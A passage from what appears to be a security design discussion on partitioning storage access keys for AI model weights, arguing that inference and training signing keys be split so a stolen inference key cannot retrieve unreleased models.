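| Key for storage administration | All weights | All weights | All weights |

Separate keys give no extra protection in the middle column because a thief with the inference key could still get any file from storage. The result in the right column requires storage to accept tokens signed with the inference key only for released models, and tokens signed with the training key only for models in training. If researchers start each new model from an old one, the training key will need access to both groups.

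Inference is the best candidate for the first split. It runs on many servers, often in several data centres or a partner's cloud, so its signing service is probably the most exposed. Its servers also don't need unreleased models, except for a few that test them before release. Those few should belong to the training partition until the release date, because moving them earlier would let a thief with the inference key take the unreleased model.
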